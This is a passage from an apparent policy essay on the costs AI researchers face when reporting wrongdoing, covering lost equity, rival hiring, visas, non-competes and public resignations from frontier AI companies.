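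A researcher with a rival's offer loses less than the ordinary employee, even in dollars. But if she is only 80 percent sure of getting such an offer, her expected loss is about $703,000, or 21 months' salary, and nearly all of that comes from the 20 percent chance that no frontier company would hire her. If she is 99 percent sure, her expected loss falls to about $65,000. Whether a researcher reports may therefore depend heavily on how she expects rivals to react.

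No one has measured how reporting wrongdoing affects an AI researcher's chances of being hired by a rival company. The rival's managers might admire an evaluator who exposed a falsified safety test, or might fear that she would expose them too. That fear would be worse if her old employer said it had dismissed her for mishandling confidential information, as in the disputed OpenAI cases. An accountant who makes enemies at one firm can apply to hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their managers often know one another.

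Unemployment benefits make little difference to someone in this position. North Carolina's cut would raise the ordinary employee's loss from $34,000 to $41,000, but would add less than 0.1 percent to the loss in the last column. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's finding probably holds for AI researchers in that they should report more if dismissal would cost them less. To have a similar effect, though, a policy would have to protect their equity, for example by letting shares continue to vest while an independent body examined a retaliation claim.

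The dollar totals may exaggerate how afraid researchers are. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock can lose $3 million and still never need to work again, while an ordinary employee might lose their home over $34,000. Early employees with money in the bank may be the freest people in the company to speak, and recent hires with large unvested grants among the least free. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so employees may still depend on the company after their shares vest. A stock market listing should reduce that dependence once employees can sell, but a damaging report just before the listing could cost everyone a lot of money.

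A researcher on a work visa who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. On that visa, the researcher in the last column, who needed three months to find work, might have had to leave. Dahl and Knepper cite research finding that a US immigration enforcement program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions, and that injuries then rose. Those workers faced very different risks from an engineer with a valid visa, but a threat to the right to stay can deter both from complaining. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help it investigate crimes.

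A researcher's ability to change jobs also depends on location. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher dismissed in San Francisco can start at a rival the following week. British courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete terms of up to a year for some staff in Britain. DeepMind may pay people during that time, but a year is long enough in this field for a researcher's knowledge to become outdated. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a legally protected disclosure, so the researcher may be free to report the company but unable to join its competitor.

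### Resigning in public

Some AI researchers resign and publicly say why. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at AI companies to consider calling for different conditions. According to Nolan, Anthropic had previously faced little public criticism of this kind.

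A resignation can be more persuasive than a complaint because the person gives something up and managers can no longer threaten their job. It can also start a discussion among those who stay. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI systems, responded to Coxon in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern among employees tends to increase with seniority. He evidently thought he could say so and keep his job, so public criticism doesn't always require leaving Anthropic. But he was agreeing with a general warning, and a colleague who wanted to disclose a particular test result couldn't assume that the company would tolerate it.

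Public resignations are also a poor guide to how many people leave over wrongdoing. Suppose 20 researchers leave a company because of safety worries. Two publish their reasons, and 18 tell their managers they want a new challenge. Outsiders, and managers who believed the 18, would know of only two objections. The company would also have lost 20 people who might have objected to its next decision. If their replacements were less worried about safety, managers would hear fewer objections even though the company's models were no safer.

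Some employees disclose specific facts when they resign. Jack Poulson, a Google researcher, spent about a month asking for an internal explanation of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly building for China. He then resigned and spoke publicly, which gave outsiders a particular product to ask about, unlike Coxon's general warning. AIWI credits him with contributing to the end of the project.

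Whistleblowers' careers vary widely after they speak out. Of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI collected, three founded organizations that work on AI accountability and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. These proportions mean little, because AIWI chose well-documented cases. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. That award would cover only a small part of a long period without work.

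Leaving also ends a researcher's access to the evidence. The evaluator who resigns over a falsified score can describe what she saw, but she can't check the test logs to answer a regulator's follow-up question or see whether the company corrects the score. If she can report safely, she will usually do more good by reporting before she resigns. The engineer loses less by leaving first, since his managers already know his objection and his case doesn't depend on a hidden record. He can still help outsiders if he says exactly which decision made him leave.
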